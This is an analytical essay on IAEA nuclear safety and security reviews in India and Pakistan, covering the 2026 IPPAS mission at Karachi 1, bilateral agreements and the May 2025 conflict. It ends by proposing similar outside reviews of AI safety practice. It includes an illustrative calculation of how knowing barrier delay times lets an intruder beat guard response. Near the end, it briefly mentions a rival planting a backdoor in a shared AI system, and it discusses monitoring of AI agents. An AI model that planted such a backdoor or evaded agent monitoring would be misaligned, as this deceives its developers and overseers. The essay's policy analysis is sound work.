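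The IAEA's security review, the International Physical Protection Advisory Service (IPPAS), began in 1995. Under the IAEA's *International Physical Protection Advisory Service (IPPAS) Guidelines* (2014), a government chooses from five modules: its national laws and regulation, a nuclear facility, transport, radioactive sources such as those in hospitals, and computer security. At a facility, the review team looks at how the plant identifies likely targets, checks the backgrounds of its staff, trains its guards and maintains its alarms and barriers.

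It also looks at how security officers work with the people who account for nuclear material. A fence does not stop an employee who takes out small amounts over several months, but careful accounts can reveal the loss. The plant keeps these accounts itself, partly to catch thieves, and they are separate from the IAEA's safeguards checks. In May 2025 the IAEA was still preparing a sixth module on accounting and control, according to its *Strengthening Global Nuclear Security Through IPPAS Missions* (2025).

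Detection, delay and response make up a plant's physical protection, and they work together only if

time the intruder still needs after the first alarm > time the guards need to arrive

Suppose the barriers between the fence and a pump room delay an intruder for six minutes and the guards take four to arrive, which leaves two minutes to spare. An intruder who knows that one steel door accounts for three of the six minutes can bring a tool that opens it in 30 seconds. He then reaches the pump room in three and a half minutes, before the guards arrive.

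For this reason, plants keep delay and response times secret, along with the "design basis threat", the official description of the attackers a plant must be able to defeat. The guidelines warn that a team may not get this information, or have time to use it, and so may be unable to assess whether the protection would work. The team reviews how the plant tests its own protection. A good IPPAS result is therefore much stronger evidence of sound rules and habits than it is that the guards would defeat an attack.

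### Why a weak fence is more sensitive than a weak fire door

Publishing a report of a worn pump seal does not make the seal fail sooner, and it may help other plants with the same pump, which can check theirs. But publishing a security weakness adds to the danger until the plant has repaired it, because an intruder who learns that one stretch of fence has no working alarm will probably go there.

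Publishing some safety findings could also help an intruder a little. At Rajasthan in 2012, the OSART team's first proposal concerned fire doors that might not close properly, and an intruder could use such a door. But the public summary named no door, and the station had more than a year to act before the follow-up team came. A security finding that vague would also be safe to publish, but it would be of little use to the people who had to fix the weakness.

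The IAEA's rules for the two services reflect this difference.

| | OSART mission | IPPAS mission |
|---|---|---|
| Leader | An IAEA official | An expert from a member state, chosen with the host's consent |
| Host's say over the team | Clears reviewers for site access | Formally approves the whole team |
| Reviewers' notes | For the host and the IAEA | Sensitive notes destroyed or returned before the team leaves |
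| Report | Public after 90 days unless the state objects | One copy each for the host and the IAEA, closed unless the host agrees |

Countries without nuclear weapons accept the same secrecy. Finland has hosted three IPPAS missions. Petteri Tiippana, the head of Finland's regulator, lists the confidential exchange among the main benefits in the IAEA's *International Physical Protection Advisory Service (IPPAS)*, a booklet marking the first 100 missions. He adds that Finland is using the latest findings to rewrite its Nuclear Energy Act, so a confidential report can still lead to a public change in the law.

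The IAEA shares strengths more freely than weaknesses. Its database of more than 500 good practices is open only to officials designated by member states, and the booklet lists 100 of the practices without naming the countries.

### Doors that must open in a fire and stay locked against intruders

Safety and security rules can conflict over a single door. In a hypothetical room containing an emergency diesel generator, fire safety requires a door that closes by itself, holds back flames and opens from the inside without a key. Because sabotage there could lead to a release of radiation, the room is also a "vital area", so the door must stay locked from the outside and set off an alarm if someone forces it.

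A bar on the inside solves most of this. Anyone in the room can push it to get out, which sounds an alarm. The exit should lead into another fenced area, so that a person who leaves in a hurry is still on the site. An employee could push the bar to let in an accomplice, but the guards would know at once which door had opened.

Access control is harder during a power failure. An electric lock that releases when the power fails also admits an intruder who has cut the cable, while one that stays locked may keep out the operators. In the 1993 Narora accident, a fire cut off all power to the unit, so a plant has to plan for staff moving around without power.

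Suppose operators must start a backup pump within 30 minutes of losing power. Walking to it takes six minutes and starting it takes 15, which leaves nine to spare. If they also have to wait four minutes for a guard with a key at each of three locked doors, the job takes 33 minutes, which is too long. The plant could fit the locks with backup batteries, keep a set of keys in the control room, or send a guard to each door as soon as the power fails.

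An OSART reviewer would follow an operator through a drill, time each step and ask who holds the keys to any locked doors. If the locks caused a delay, the team would recommend that the plant make sure staff can reach the pump in time when the power is off. The reviewer does not need to know how many guards are on duty or what the locks are made of. The team would leave the choice of remedy to the plant's operations and security managers, and the national regulator can then check that it meets both safety and security rules.

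An IPPAS team would worry instead that the spare keys might reach the wrong person. The IAEA's booklet describes several practices that combine safety and security. At one plant, guards accompany operators on their rounds and learn what normal conditions look like. Another has a written procedure for shutting down the reactor if an intruder enters a vital area. A third maintains and tests its security equipment as strictly as its safety systems.

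### Pakistan's first security mission

Preparations began at least two years ahead. In September 2024, an IAEA-led team with experts from Lithuania and Britain taught a three-day course to 26 officials at PNRA's headquarters in Islamabad, according to PNRA's *National Workshop on International Physical Protection Advisory Services (IPPAS)*. The officials came from PNRA, PAEC, the foreign ministry and the Strategic Plans Division, the secretariat of the body that commands Pakistan's nuclear weapons.

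The mission, the 112th in the programme, ran from 28 September to 9 October 2026, at the government's request and with PNRA as host. Khammar Mrabit, a former head of Morocco's nuclear regulator, led a team of seven, with experts from China, Romania, Russia and Slovakia and two IAEA staff members. A host must approve its IPPAS team, so Pakistan agreed to this list of countries, though it may not have proposed it.

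On 9 October the IAEA said in a press release, which BolNews' *Pakistan's Nuclear Security* follows closely, that the team had found Pakistan's security regime "robust" and "appropriately implemented at the facility visited". The first judgement covers the whole country and is based on laws, regulations and meetings with PNRA, PAEC and "other relevant national stakeholders", whom the IAEA did not name. Only the second is based on observing security at a plant, and the team visited just one, Karachi 1.

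The IAEA described a review of national law and regulation and of one facility. It mentioned no review of transport, radioactive sources or computer security, the subjects of the other three IPPAS modules. NDTV's *Once Notorious 'Nuke Walmart', Pak Wins Nuclear Watchdog's Nod. India Wary* reports that the weapons facilities were outside the scope. The Convention on the Physical Protection of Nuclear Material, the main treaty against which IPPAS teams measure a country, would not have put them in scope either, because its 2005 amendment covers only peaceful facilities and material.

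The team also made recommendations and suggestions, but Infobae's *El OIEA evalúa por primera vez la seguridad nuclear de Pakistán* (2026) notes that the IAEA did not publish their content. Nor did it say how many there were, although it had done so for the review of Pakistan's regulator. An outsider can learn little from the word "robust" alone, since the IAEA also used it after its second IPPAS mission to the United States.

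Officials and newspapers then overstated the result. PNRA's chairman, Zia Hussain Shah, said the team's insights "validate our robust physical protection measures" and spoke of the regime "across facilities and activities", though the team had visited only one site. He also called the findings a baseline for improvement, which is closer to what the IAEA said. Rediff's headline, *IAEA clean chit for Pakistan's nuclear weapons* (2026), went much further, and the article does not support it.

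Rakesh Sood, a former Indian disarmament envoy, told NDTV that Pakistan "needs such certificates for reasons that are well known". He meant the network of A. Q. Khan, the Pakistani scientist whose associates sold enrichment technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea. The IPPAS team wasn't asked about the network, which came out of an enrichment programme that no foreign reviewer has seen. A better fence at Karachi would not have stopped a senior insider with official access elsewhere.

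### Why Karachi 1?

According to public statements by the IAEA and PNRA, the team saw dismantling work and spent fuel storage at a reactor that PAEC had closed five years earlier. The statements do not explain why the team went there.

Karachi 1 still has a lot of spent fuel to protect. The reactor would have discharged very roughly 300 tonnes over its life if its load factor stayed near 28 per cent and its burn-up was similar to that of the Indian heavy-water reactors. That fuel would contain about a tonne of plutonium, or some 50 grams a bundle. A thief who wanted the 8 kilograms needed for one bomb would have to steal about 160 radioactive bundles and process them in a chemical plant. Sabotage is the more realistic danger, because an explosion in the store could spread radioactive material.

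Dismantling a plant creates its own security problems. Contractors bring in cutting equipment, crews open up walls that served as barriers, and lorries carry scrap out through the gate. Karachi 1 is Pakistan's first power reactor to reach this stage, so PAEC could benefit from the advice, which may be enough to explain the choice.

The visit will have revealed little about security at the running reactors. An intruder who disables the cooling at an operating plant can cause fuel to melt within hours, whereas fuel that has cooled for five years gives off far less heat, leaving much more time to respond. Guards at a running plant must also protect equipment that operators need to reach quickly, and cope with hundreds of temporary workers during a maintenance shutdown. The team will have learned something about security at Karachi 2 and 3 if they share guards or an outer fence with the old reactor,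 but the IAEA has not said whether they do.

Foreigners also knew Karachi 1 better than any other Pakistani plant. OSART, WANO and ageing teams had already visited it, as had safeguards inspectors. The IAEA's head of nuclear security, Raja Adnan, went there in December 2019, according to The Express Tribune's *International atomic watchdog commends nuclear security measures taken by Pakistan*. It is fair to infer that the government preferred a site where it had least to reveal, but nobody has confirmed this.

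Like Pakistan, the United States has chosen a modest site for review: its second IPPAS team visited a small facility for reactor physics experiments. But that facility is at Sandia National Laboratories, which designs parts of American warheads. The United States therefore let foreign experts onto the grounds of a weapons laboratory, though only to see one building. No Pakistani weapons site has had such a visit.

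### Pakistanis on other countries' teams

Pakistan has also sent reviewers abroad. Its experts joined an IPPAS mission to China in 2026, the chairman of PAEC told the IAEA's board that September (APP, *Pakistan reaffirms commitment to nuclear safety & security*, 2026). A Chinese expert was on the team that came to Karachi a few weeks later.

Serving on a review team prepares officials to host one, because they see what reviewers ask for and how they handle the answers. Team members must sign a confidentiality undertaking, so they cannot simply take another country's security plans home, but they can copy methods that work. Two friendly countries that review each other may each have a reason to be lenient. IPPAS reduces this risk by mixing nationalities on its teams, and nothing public suggests that such leniency occurred here.

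Pakistan also trains people from other countries. The IAEA made Pakistan's National Institute of Safety and Security a partner institution in 2022 and signed an arrangement with a second centre, which specialises in security, in May 2024, according to *Pakistan's Robust Nuclear Safety and Security Regime*, from the Ministry of Foreign Affairs. The IAEA's praise for Pakistan's contribution to the security workforce refers to this training, which is easier for outsiders to observe than the guards are.

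### India's promise of 2016

Nuclear Security Summit 2016's *Fact Sheet* describes how a group of states pledged at the 2014 summit to apply the IAEA's main security guidance and accept voluntary peer reviews. India stayed out. In early 2016, The Hindu's editorial *The need to pre-empt nuclear terrorism* listed it with Russia, China and Pakistan as hold-outs, when more than two-thirds of the participating states had joined.

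India changed its position at the last summit, which ended on 1 April 2016. Prime Minister Narendra Modi announced that India would subscribe, give another $1 million to the IAEA's nuclear security fund and hold a workshop on IPPAS, NDTV reported at the time. India formalised the commitment that June in the IAEA's *Communication of 20 June 2016 from the Permanent Mission of India* (2016). According to the Belfer Center's *India and Nuclear Security Summit*, subscribers undertake periodic self-assessments and international peer reviews such as IPPAS. The reviews are voluntary and have no deadline. A workshop teaches officials about the service without giving reviewers access to a plant.

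Pakistan was outside the pledge in early 2016 and has since hosted a mission, while India joined and apparently has not.

Indian officials have not publicly explained why. India's *National Progress Report* for the 2016 Nuclear Security Summit comes closest to an explanation. It attributes the security of the country's nuclear material to "robust oversight" by AERB and cites the IAEA's IRRS review in support. That is a weak substitute, because the 2015 IRRS team did not test guards or barriers, and AERB does not oversee the material at BARC.

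Analysts have looked more at India's attitude to the summits than at IPPAS. The Carnegie Endowment (2014) judged that the summits had only partly succeeded in persuading India to strengthen its security practices. The Belfer Center's article read the 2016 pledge as a sign of growing confidence in dealing with the outside world. Eurasia Review's *Nuclear Security Summit* stressed India's pride. India objected when President Obama named it together with Pakistan as places where he wanted to see progress, as it had objected to earlier comparisons of the two countries' nuclear security. Sood's remark about certificates fits that attitude, since a government that thinks only suspect countries need certificates will be slow to ask for one.

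Sovereignty and secrecy look like weaker explanations for India's reluctance to host a security review. Pakistan holds just as firmly that security is a state's own business, yet it hosted an IPPAS team. Three weeks before the team arrived, PAEC's chairman told the IAEA's board that responsibility for security rests "exclusively and entirely" with the state. As for secrecy, India could show a team Rajasthan 3 and 4, which the IAEA has already reviewed for safety, or the idle Rajasthan 1, the nearest Indian equivalent of Karachi 1, without disclosing anything about weapons. India most likely sees little to gain and dislikes the implied comparison with Pakistan, but that is an inference from its conduct elsewhere.

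### What the rankings measure

The best-known independent comparison is the Nuclear Security Index, published by the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a non-profit organisation in Washington. The 2023 edition gave Pakistan 49 points and India 40 for protecting weapons-usable material against theft, Aaj English TV reported. Pakistan also ranked above India on a separate list of 47 countries for the security of nuclear facilities, sharing 32nd place with Russia and Israel.

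Pakistan's overall score combines widely different category scores. According to The Standard, it received 100 for domestic commitments and capacity, 44 for global norms and 21 for its risk environment, which includes political stability. Pakistan can influence the first score by passing laws, but has much less control over the last.

Most of Pakistan's gains in the Nuclear Security Index have come from new regulations. DefenceTalk, writing about the 2020 edition, attributes the improvements to rules on guarding sites in 2014, cybersecurity in 2016 and insider threats in 2018. Further regulations then raised Pakistan's score for security and control measures by 25 points, the second-largest rise in that category for any country since the index began in 2012. Its growing stocks of weapons-usable material counted against it in the same edition.

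The NTI index is a good guide to what a government has committed itself to do, but it gives little evidence of whether guards do it, so India's lower score does not show that nuclear material would be easier to steal there. IPPAS gives better evidence of practice because its experts visit at least one site, but it publishes no scores, so nobody can use it to rank countries. NTI has announced a 2026 edition of its index, and the new scores may differ from those of 2023.

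### How far the subject has opened

Foreign reviewers may now examine safety, safeguards and security at a civil plant in Pakistan. Weapons sites remain closed, but keeping them separate from civil sites is harder in security than in safety. PNRA regulates civil safety, while the National Command Authority, chaired by the prime minister, oversees both nuclear security and the weapons. If the same establishment vets guards for reactors and for warhead stores, an answer about Karachi 1 could reveal something about the stores. IPPAS handles this by letting the government decide what sensitive information to share, which limits what the team can assess.

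India still follows the older division, in which foreign teams review safety, safeguards inspectors visit the listed plants, and Indian officials handle security. The separation is never complete, because a WANO reviewer who spends two weeks at Kaiga passes the guards every morning and sees how they check badges, though he does not learn how long they would take to reach the pump house.

A host may invite an IPPAS follow-up three or four years after the first mission, which for Pakistan would mean 2029 or 2030. A second team could check whether PAEC had acted on the first team's recommendations and, if the government agreed, visit Chashma or one of the operating reactors at Karachi.

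## Judging what each government gained

Neither India nor Pakistan has published an account of what it expected from foreign reviewers. Officials' remarks and the timing of the invitations suggest that both wanted technical help and better standing with other governments, especially those that sell reactors and fuel. India also wanted to calm its own public. Greater trust between the two rivals would be a further gain, though officials rarely mention it. There is good evidence that the reviews brought technical help, but the evidence for the other gains is much weaker.

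### Technical help

In January 2004 the OSART team at Chashma 1 wrote that the plant "has difficulty due to isolation from the rest of the nuclear industry". The IAEA reported that the team expected an agency support project to help significantly, and that the plant had already begun improvements with IAEA backing. Some of the credit for Chashma's later progress therefore belongs to that project, since a support project can bring experts back for years after a three-week review ends.

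The review eased Pakistan's isolation a little. Supplier rules kept French and Canadian companies from selling Pakistan a reactor, but engineers from both countries could still spend three weeks working beside Chashma's staff.

Nuclear safety remains one of the main areas in which the IAEA supports Pakistan. In *Harnessing Nuclear Technology for Peace and Prosperity*, Pakistan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs cites the country's high implementation rate in the agency's cooperation programme. That rate measures how much of the planned work gets done, so it is poor evidence of how well the reactors run.

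Pakistan made the clearest gain, at Karachi 1. After 1990, Canada would help only with safety work that the IAEA had recommended, so Pakistan needed the agency's advice to get the Canadian specialists who removed the sagging fuel channel.

India needed the help less than Pakistan did, because by 2012 it had been building its own reactors for decades and receiving WANO teams for 14 years. The government never published its reasons for showing the IAEA Rajasthan 3 and 4, but G. Nageshwar Rao, NPCIL's director of operations, told NDTV that heavy-water reactors were India's mainstay and would last another half a century, so lessons about them would bring the most benefit. NPCIL later decided to make the recommended changes in similar units, which fits his explanation.

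### Calming the public at home

The Indian government was also thinking of its own citizens in 2012. The Fukushima accident had increased fears about nuclear power, and people living near Kudankulam, in Tamil Nadu, were trying to stop the start-up of a 1,000-megawatt Russian reactor. According to NDTV, Prime Minister Manmohan Singh prodded the Department of Atomic Energy into accepting the IAEA review. Unnamed sources quoted in The Statesman's *IAEA team to conduct safety review of two atomic plants* (2012) expected the visit to address the protesters' fears.

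When the team left, Rao told NDTV, "Here onwards people should not have apprehensions about Indian atomic reactors." He hoped the IAEA's endorsement would quieten the opposition at Kudankulam. But the team had reviewed two Indian-built heavy-water units, and the protesters were worried about a foreign reactor of a different type that had not yet started up.

A. Gopalakrishnan, the former AERB chairman, was unconvinced and wanted an open inspection of Tarapur 1 and 2, American boiling-water reactors dating from 1969. He called them "totally unsafe" because they resembled the reactors that had failed at Fukushima. Rao replied that NPCIL had no objection if the government wanted the IAEA to review them. India's 2022 report to the Convention on Nuclear Safety (CNS) still listed only the Rajasthan mission.

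No opinion survey shows whether the review changed anyone's mind. The start-up of Kudankulam 1 in 2013 doesn't show this either, because a government can open a reactor even when people living nearby object.

Some newspapers and broadcasters made the review sound like more than it was. NDTV reported that Rajasthan's reactors were "among the best in the world" and quoted Miroslav Lipar, the IAEA's head of operational safety, as saying that India had "emerged a winner with a high global safety rank". An OSART mission doesn't rank plants, so if Lipar used those words, he went further than the method allows. He also told NDTV that fire protection and electrical cabling needed improvement, which is much closer to what the team found.

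NDTV also wrongly described the visit as the first international peer review of India's home-built reactors. WANO's reviews had begun 14 years earlier, but they are confidential, so even a journalist covering nuclear power could miss them, and the government got no public credit.

In 2015 *The Hindu* confused a safety review with safeguards. The IRRS team had advised AERB, India's nuclear regulator, to consider sending its own inspectors to power stations more often. The paper reported that the IAEA wanted India to allow more on-site inspections at plants under international safeguards, which would have meant more visits by the agency's safeguards inspectors. Readers who believed this would have thought the IAEA was pressing India about its weapons programme. *Rediff* made the same mistake in Pakistan's favour with its 2026 headline about a "clean chit" for the country's weapons.

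### Standing with other governments

Pakistan can point to the honour of having Faizan Mansoor preside over the tenth review meeting of the Convention on Nuclear Safety, in Vienna in April 2026. Delegates elected him in September 2024, when he was chairman of the Pakistan Nuclear Regulatory Authority (PNRA). Zamir Ahmed Awan, a Pakistani commentator, wrote in Modern Diplomacy's *Convention on Nuclear Safety* that the unopposed election reflected international trust in Pakistan's "exemplary record in nuclear safety".

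The presidency is only a limited endorsement of Pakistan. The president chairs the plenary sessions, deals with procedural questions together with the chairs of the country groups, and recommends topics for the next round of national reports. The country groups, not the president, judge each country's reactors, and they do so by consensus. Still, 87 of the convention's 98 members took part, including Japan, whose delegate served as a vice-president, and nobody seems to have found a Pakistani president embarrassing. Pakistan's long record of hosting missions and filing reports probably helped, but the members published no reasons for their choice.

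Twelve countries had put their national reports on the IAEA's website by the time of the meeting, according to the Convention on Nuclear Safety's summary report. Neither Pakistan nor India was among them. The IAEA was due to post the remaining reports 90 days later unless a government objected.

Good standing among safety regulators has not brought reactor sales. By September 2008 Pakistan had hosted three OSART missions and India none, yet the Nuclear Suppliers Group gave its waiver to India. It did so because the United States wanted the deal and India had offered to put a list of reactors under safeguards. Pakistan has since hosted a fourth OSART mission, two reviews of its regulator and a security mission, and it still has no waiver. India's reviews have not removed the main obstacle to its joining the group either. In 2015 The Hindu mentioned the review of India's regulator alongside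 its ambition to join, but said India remained outside because it refused to sign the NPT.

China has kept selling reactors to Pakistan without a waiver, and no public document suggests that it waited for an OSART report. Canada is the only supplier known to have tied its help to the IAEA's safety advice, and it was offering to repair an old reactor, not to supply a new one.

### Does safety cooperation reward staying outside the treaty?

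In October 2026 Pakistan complained that discriminatory exemptions and selective safeguards were undermining the non-proliferation system, particularly in South Asia, Sputnik Arabic reported. Pakistan was referring to India's waiver. Its own reactor purchases from China leave it open to a similar complaint.

Critics of nuclear cooperation with both states argue more generally that it weakens the bargain in which most NPT members gave up the bomb for a share in peaceful nuclear technology. If India and Pakistan can get that technology while keeping their bombs, membership is worth less, and a government thinking of leaving the treaty has less to lose.

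The argument is about trade, but it can be stretched to cover safety reviews. Better-run reactors produce more plutonium as well as more electricity. Suppose WANO's advice raised the output of one reactor at Kaiga, which is outside safeguards, from 80 to 85 per cent of full power. A reactor of that size makes about 115 kilograms of plutonium a year at 80 per cent, so it would now make

115 × 85 ÷ 80 = 122 kilograms.

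The extra 7 kilograms of plutonium is nearly enough for a bomb by the IAEA's measure, though it is of the poor grade that normal operation produces. Kaiga's four reactors together already produce about 460 kilograms a year at the lower output, so India's supply of plutonium does not depend on foreign advice about maintenance.

The reply to the critics is that wind can carry fallout from a reactor accident across borders. In NDTV's *Explained*, Syed Akbaruddin, a former Indian ambassador to the United Nations who also worked at the IAEA, makes a similar point about attacks on nuclear plants, arguing that nuclear risks do not stop at borders. Refusing safety help to a plant's owner on principle does not protect people living downwind of Chashma or Rajasthan.

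Withholding help has also had little effect on either government's policy, since Canada's 1976 embargo brought neither into the NPT. A critic could answer that the embargo was also a warning to other countries against following India, and nobody can measure how well that worked. That argument is much stronger against selling reactors and fuel than against giving safety advice, such as telling an operator that its fire doors don't close.

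### What India and Pakistan have promised each other

India and Pakistan have managed their nuclear rivalry mainly through bilateral agreements. Israel's bombing of an Iraqi reactor in 1981 led Pakistan to fear an Indian attack on its enrichment plant. Mehmood (2024), in *Assessing the Efficacy of the India-Pakistan Agreement on Prohibition of Attack*, recounts that Pakistan's senior nuclear scientist, Munir Ahmad Khan, warned his Indian counterpart, Raja Ramanna, in 1983 that Pakistan would retaliate against nuclear facilities in Mumbai. Both men were in Vienna for an IAEA meeting.

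On 17 December 1985 Prime Minister Rajiv Gandhi and President Zia-ul-Haq publicly promised not to attack each other's nuclear sites. Officials took three more years to put the promise in writing. Pakistan wanted a clause on regular contacts between the two sides, but India feared that Pakistan would use it to introduce mutual inspection of nuclear facilities, which Pakistan had long proposed. Pakistan's negotiators denied this and eventually dropped the clause. Gandhi and Benazir Bhutto, by then Pakistan's prime minister, attended the signing on 31 December 1988.

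The *India-Pakistan Non-Attack Agreement* (1988), as published by the Center for Nonproliferation Studies, forbids any action "aimed at causing the destruction of, or damage to" a nuclear installation in the other country, including enrichment and reprocessing plants as well as power reactors. Every 1 January, each government gives the other the latitude and longitude of its sites. Each therefore receives the coordinates of places that no foreign safety team has publicly reported visiting, but neither may inspect the other's sites.

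The lists of nuclear sites that India and Pakistan exchange are confidential, and each side has questioned whether the other's is complete, according to NTI's *India-Pakistan Non-Attack Agreement*. Stimson Center's *Nuclear Risk Reduction Between India and Pakistan* (2024) adds that the lists leave out newly built facilities. Mehmood disagrees with critics who call the agreement symbolic. He argues that it makes commanders seek political approval before attacking a nuclear site, though he can only presume how the two militaries use the coordinates.

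The second agreement, signed on 21 February 2007, covers accidents with nuclear weapons. If an accident could cause fallout across the border or set off a nuclear war, the government responsible must notify the other immediately, using the hotlines between their foreign ministries and military headquarters. The agreement lasts five years and can be extended only if both sides agree (Indian Ministry of External Affairs, *Agreement between the Republic of India and the Islamic Republic of Pakistan*). According to the Stimson Center's paper, it leaves out accidents in the civil programmes. Both countries have joined a separate IAEA convention of 1986 that requires them to report a reactor accident likely to affect other countries.

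| | 1988 agreement | 2007 agreement | Safety reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | Attacks on any nuclear installation, civil or military | Accidents with nuclear weapons | The running of civil power reactors |
| What the rival learns | Coordinates, once a year | News of an accident | Whatever the host publishes |
| Outside check | None | None | Experts on site for two to three weeks |
| Position in late 2026 | In force, with the 35th exchange on 1 January 2026 | Extended to 2022, later status unclear | Continuing by invitation |

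ABP Live's *India, Pakistan Exchange Nuclear Installations List For 35th Straight Year* (2026) reported the latest exchange, which came less than eight months after the two countries had fought. Pakistan kept up the exchange even though, as ThePrint reported, it had claimed the right in April 2025 to suspend all its agreements with India. The 2007 agreement may have lapsed. The two governments extended it in 2012 and again to 2022, according to Pakistan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *India responds positively to Pakistan's proposal for extension in the bilateral Agreement* (2017), but neither appears to have announced another extension.

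### What safety reviews could settle in May 2025

On 22 April 2025 gunmen killed 26 civilians at Pahalgam, in Indian-controlled Kashmir. India blamed Pakistan, which denied involvement, and launched air strikes in early May. *Ceasefire Halts India, Pakistan Missile Exchange* (Kimball and Liang, 2025) describes four days of missile, drone and artillery attacks before a ceasefire on 10 May. By then India had struck an air base near the headquarters of the Strategic Plans Division, which oversees Pakistan's nuclear forces, and officials in Washington were alarmed. A safety team's findings at Chashma could not have reassured them about the command of Pakistan's weapons.

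Rumours then spread that India had hit a nuclear site in the Kirana Hills, near Sargodha, and that radiation was escaping. A supposedly official memo circulated online, announcing a leak at a facility in northern Pakistan just after midnight on 11 May. Malashenko (2025), in *Fact Check*, found inconsistencies and spelling mistakes that suggested it was forged. The Indian air force's director of operations, Air Marshal A. K. Bharti, denied that India had hit the hills. On 15 May, The Week's *No radiation leak from any nuclear facility in Pakistan IAEA* (2025) reported the IAEA's answer that, "based on information available", no nuclear facility in Pakistan had leaked.

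Fifteen months later India's account changed. General Anil Chauhan, who had headed the armed forces during the fighting, said that a loitering munition, a drone that circles until it finds a target and then dives on it, had probably hit one of the hills by accident. It was meant to find radars around Sargodha, ten kilometres away. As The Tribune's *Former CDS's Kirana Hills remarks raise questions on India's Operation Sindoor* (2026) explains, this does not contradict the IAEA, whose statement covered radiation and left open whether anything had struck the site.

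An accident does not breach the 1988 agreement, which forbids only actions aimed at causing damage. When a reporter mentioned nuclear installations at Kirana Hills in May 2025, Bharti said, "We did not know about it." If he meant it, either Pakistan had not put the site on its list of nuclear installations or the list had not reached the people planning the strikes. Outsiders cannot tell, because the lists are secret and he may have been joking.

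The IAEA did not publish the information behind its statement. The statement was stronger evidence about Chashma than about the hills. A badly damaged power reactor would release radioactive gases and iodine that instruments can detect at long range, while plutonium dust from a damaged weapons store would mostly settle close by, and distant instruments might miss it.

OSART reviewers had examined Chashma's emergency arrangements in 2015, but there was no review of Kirana Hills to consult. Contacts made through such missions help when the IAEA needs an answer quickly. Finding out whether a reactor was intact that week still took reports from the operator, the regulator and radiation monitors, because the Chashma review was ten years old.

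Cyprus Mail's *India calls for IAEA oversight of Pakistan's nuclear weapons* (2025) reported that on 15 May India's defence minister, Rajnath Singh, asked whether nuclear weapons were safe with "such an irresponsible and rogue nation" and said the IAEA should supervise Pakistan's arsenal. Pakistan's foreign ministry accused him of ignorance of the agency's mandate and, according to Dawn, called on India to investigate thefts of radioactive material on its own territory. PTC News reported that the IAEA did not respond directly to Singh's proposal.

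Pakistan was right that the IAEA has no authority to take charge of a country's weapons. India would hardly accept such supervision of its own arsenal. Neither side cited the other's safety reviews in this exchange, and doing so would have made little difference because neither had invited reviewers to examine its weapons.

### A test for trust

A government that has come to trust its rival a little more should do something it would otherwise have refused. Crediting a safety review with that trust should require a decision that changed after the review, and either an official who gave the review as a reason or no better explanation for the change.

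Mehmood traces the 1985 promise to fear of air strikes and to American encouragement. He does not include the OSART visit to Karachi 1 that year among the causes. He credits the 1988 agreement with helping both countries avoid American sanctions during 1989. That was a bigger diplomatic gain than any safety review is known to have brought, though the United States cut off most aid to Pakistan in October 1990.

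India's most open gesture to the IAEA, the Rajasthan review, came in November 2012. Indian and Pakistani experts met the following month to discuss nuclear confidence-building measures, but had not met again by 2024, according to a Stimson Center paper. The review is not necessarily to blame, but it evidently did not lead to further talks. When India accidentally fired a missile into Pakistan in March 2022, its foreign secretary did not use the hotline to explain.

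Less than a year after the fighting, India sent delegates to the April 2026 CNS meeting, which had a Pakistani president. ThePrint's *15-member delegation represents India at Convention on Nuclear Safety meeting in Vienna* (2026) lists staff from NPCIL and from BARC, the weapons laboratory, among them. India deserves some credit for attending, but staying away would have meant giving up its own place in the review. Mansoor asked delegates to keep politics out of the meeting, which helps rivals sit in the same room and also keeps their quarrel off the agenda.

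The rivalry has not eased. SIPRI, a Swedish research institute, estimated that India had 190 warheads in January 2026, up from 180 a year earlier. It thought that 12 might be deployed for the first time (The Week's *India expands nuclear arsenal to 190 warheads, deploys some for first time* (2026)). In September an Indian and a Pakistani warship collided in the Arabian Sea, and India accused Pakistan of breaking a 1991 agreement on military conduct (Hindustan Times' *India protests Pakistan warship collision* (2026)).

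Canada's help to Karachi 1 after 1990 comes closest to passing the test, because the Canadian government agreed to particular repairs on the IAEA's advice. Even then, it relied more on the IAEA's judgement than on Pakistan's. No decision by India about Pakistan, or by Pakistan about India, is known to have changed because of a safety review. An Indian engineer on a WANO team at Chashma, or a Pakistani engineer on one at Rajasthan, would be a first sign of such a change. Both operators already belong to WANO, so this would require only a visa and the host's consent, not a new treaty.

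## Using the same method to open AI safety practice

A government or company that develops artificial intelligence (AI) could copy India and Pakistan's approach to reactor reviews by inviting outsiders to review how it manages the risks of its AI systems while keeping its model weights, training methods and any military uses closed. Weights are the numbers that a model learns in training, and anyone with a copy of them can run the model. The host would agree the scope beforehand, the reviewers would compare its practices with a written standard, and the public would get a summary. Hosting the review would not oblige the host to build weaker models, just as hosting an OSART team has not obliged India or Pakistan to give up warheads.

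### Who has argued for something like it

*In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) comes close to this proposal, though it covers joint research more than visits. Its main example is the United States and China, whose academics work together more than those of any other two countries, while their governments cooperate much less. It identifies four risks in joint safety work. Such work could advance frontier AI worldwide, help a rival catch up, reveal secrets about other technology, or let a rival's staff do damage, for instance by planting a backdoor in a shared system.

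They then compared four areas of work against these risks. They judged shared protocols and methods of verifying claims to be easier for rivals to cooperate on, and shared infrastructure and model testing to be harder. Protocols mostly record what every party already knows, and verification can be limited to confirming a claim the other side has already made. But testing whether a model can help with biological or nuclear weapons involves information that governments guard closely. A hosted review of safety practice would consist mostly of protocols, with some verification.

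In one of their historical examples, the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for permissive action links in the early 1960s. These devices prevent anyone from detonating a nuclear weapon without authority. The early versions were simple enough to explain without giving away weapons secrets. Rivals have therefore shared safety knowledge about the weapon itself, although passing on a design did not require the Americans to let anyone examine their arsenal.

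AI reviewers would have weaker standards to check against than an OSART team has. Karnofsky (2024), in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, contrasts AI with industries such as nuclear power, where operators regularly carry out extensive risk assessments. He argues that AI companies should adopt rough safety rules early and keep revising them, because waiting for mature research could take decades. Reviewers would then have to judge a company by rules it calls provisional. He thinks critics should look at how often a company revises its rules and whether it eventually settles the questions it has listed as open, and reviewers could still check both.

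### Which practices a review could open

| Practice | What reviewers would need to see | What they would learn about capabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Staff training | Course records, interviews | Almost nothing |
| Emergency plans | The plan and a drill | Almost nothing |
| Incident reporting | The register and a sample of cases | Usually little |
| Release decisions | Minutes, and who could have stopped a release | Little, if the host removes test scores |
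| Monitoring of AI agents | Alerts and records of what the agents did | A fair amount |
| Protection of weights | How the company tests its defences | Little, but much that would help a thief |
| Tests for dangerous capabilities | The questions, the methods and the scores | The capability itself |

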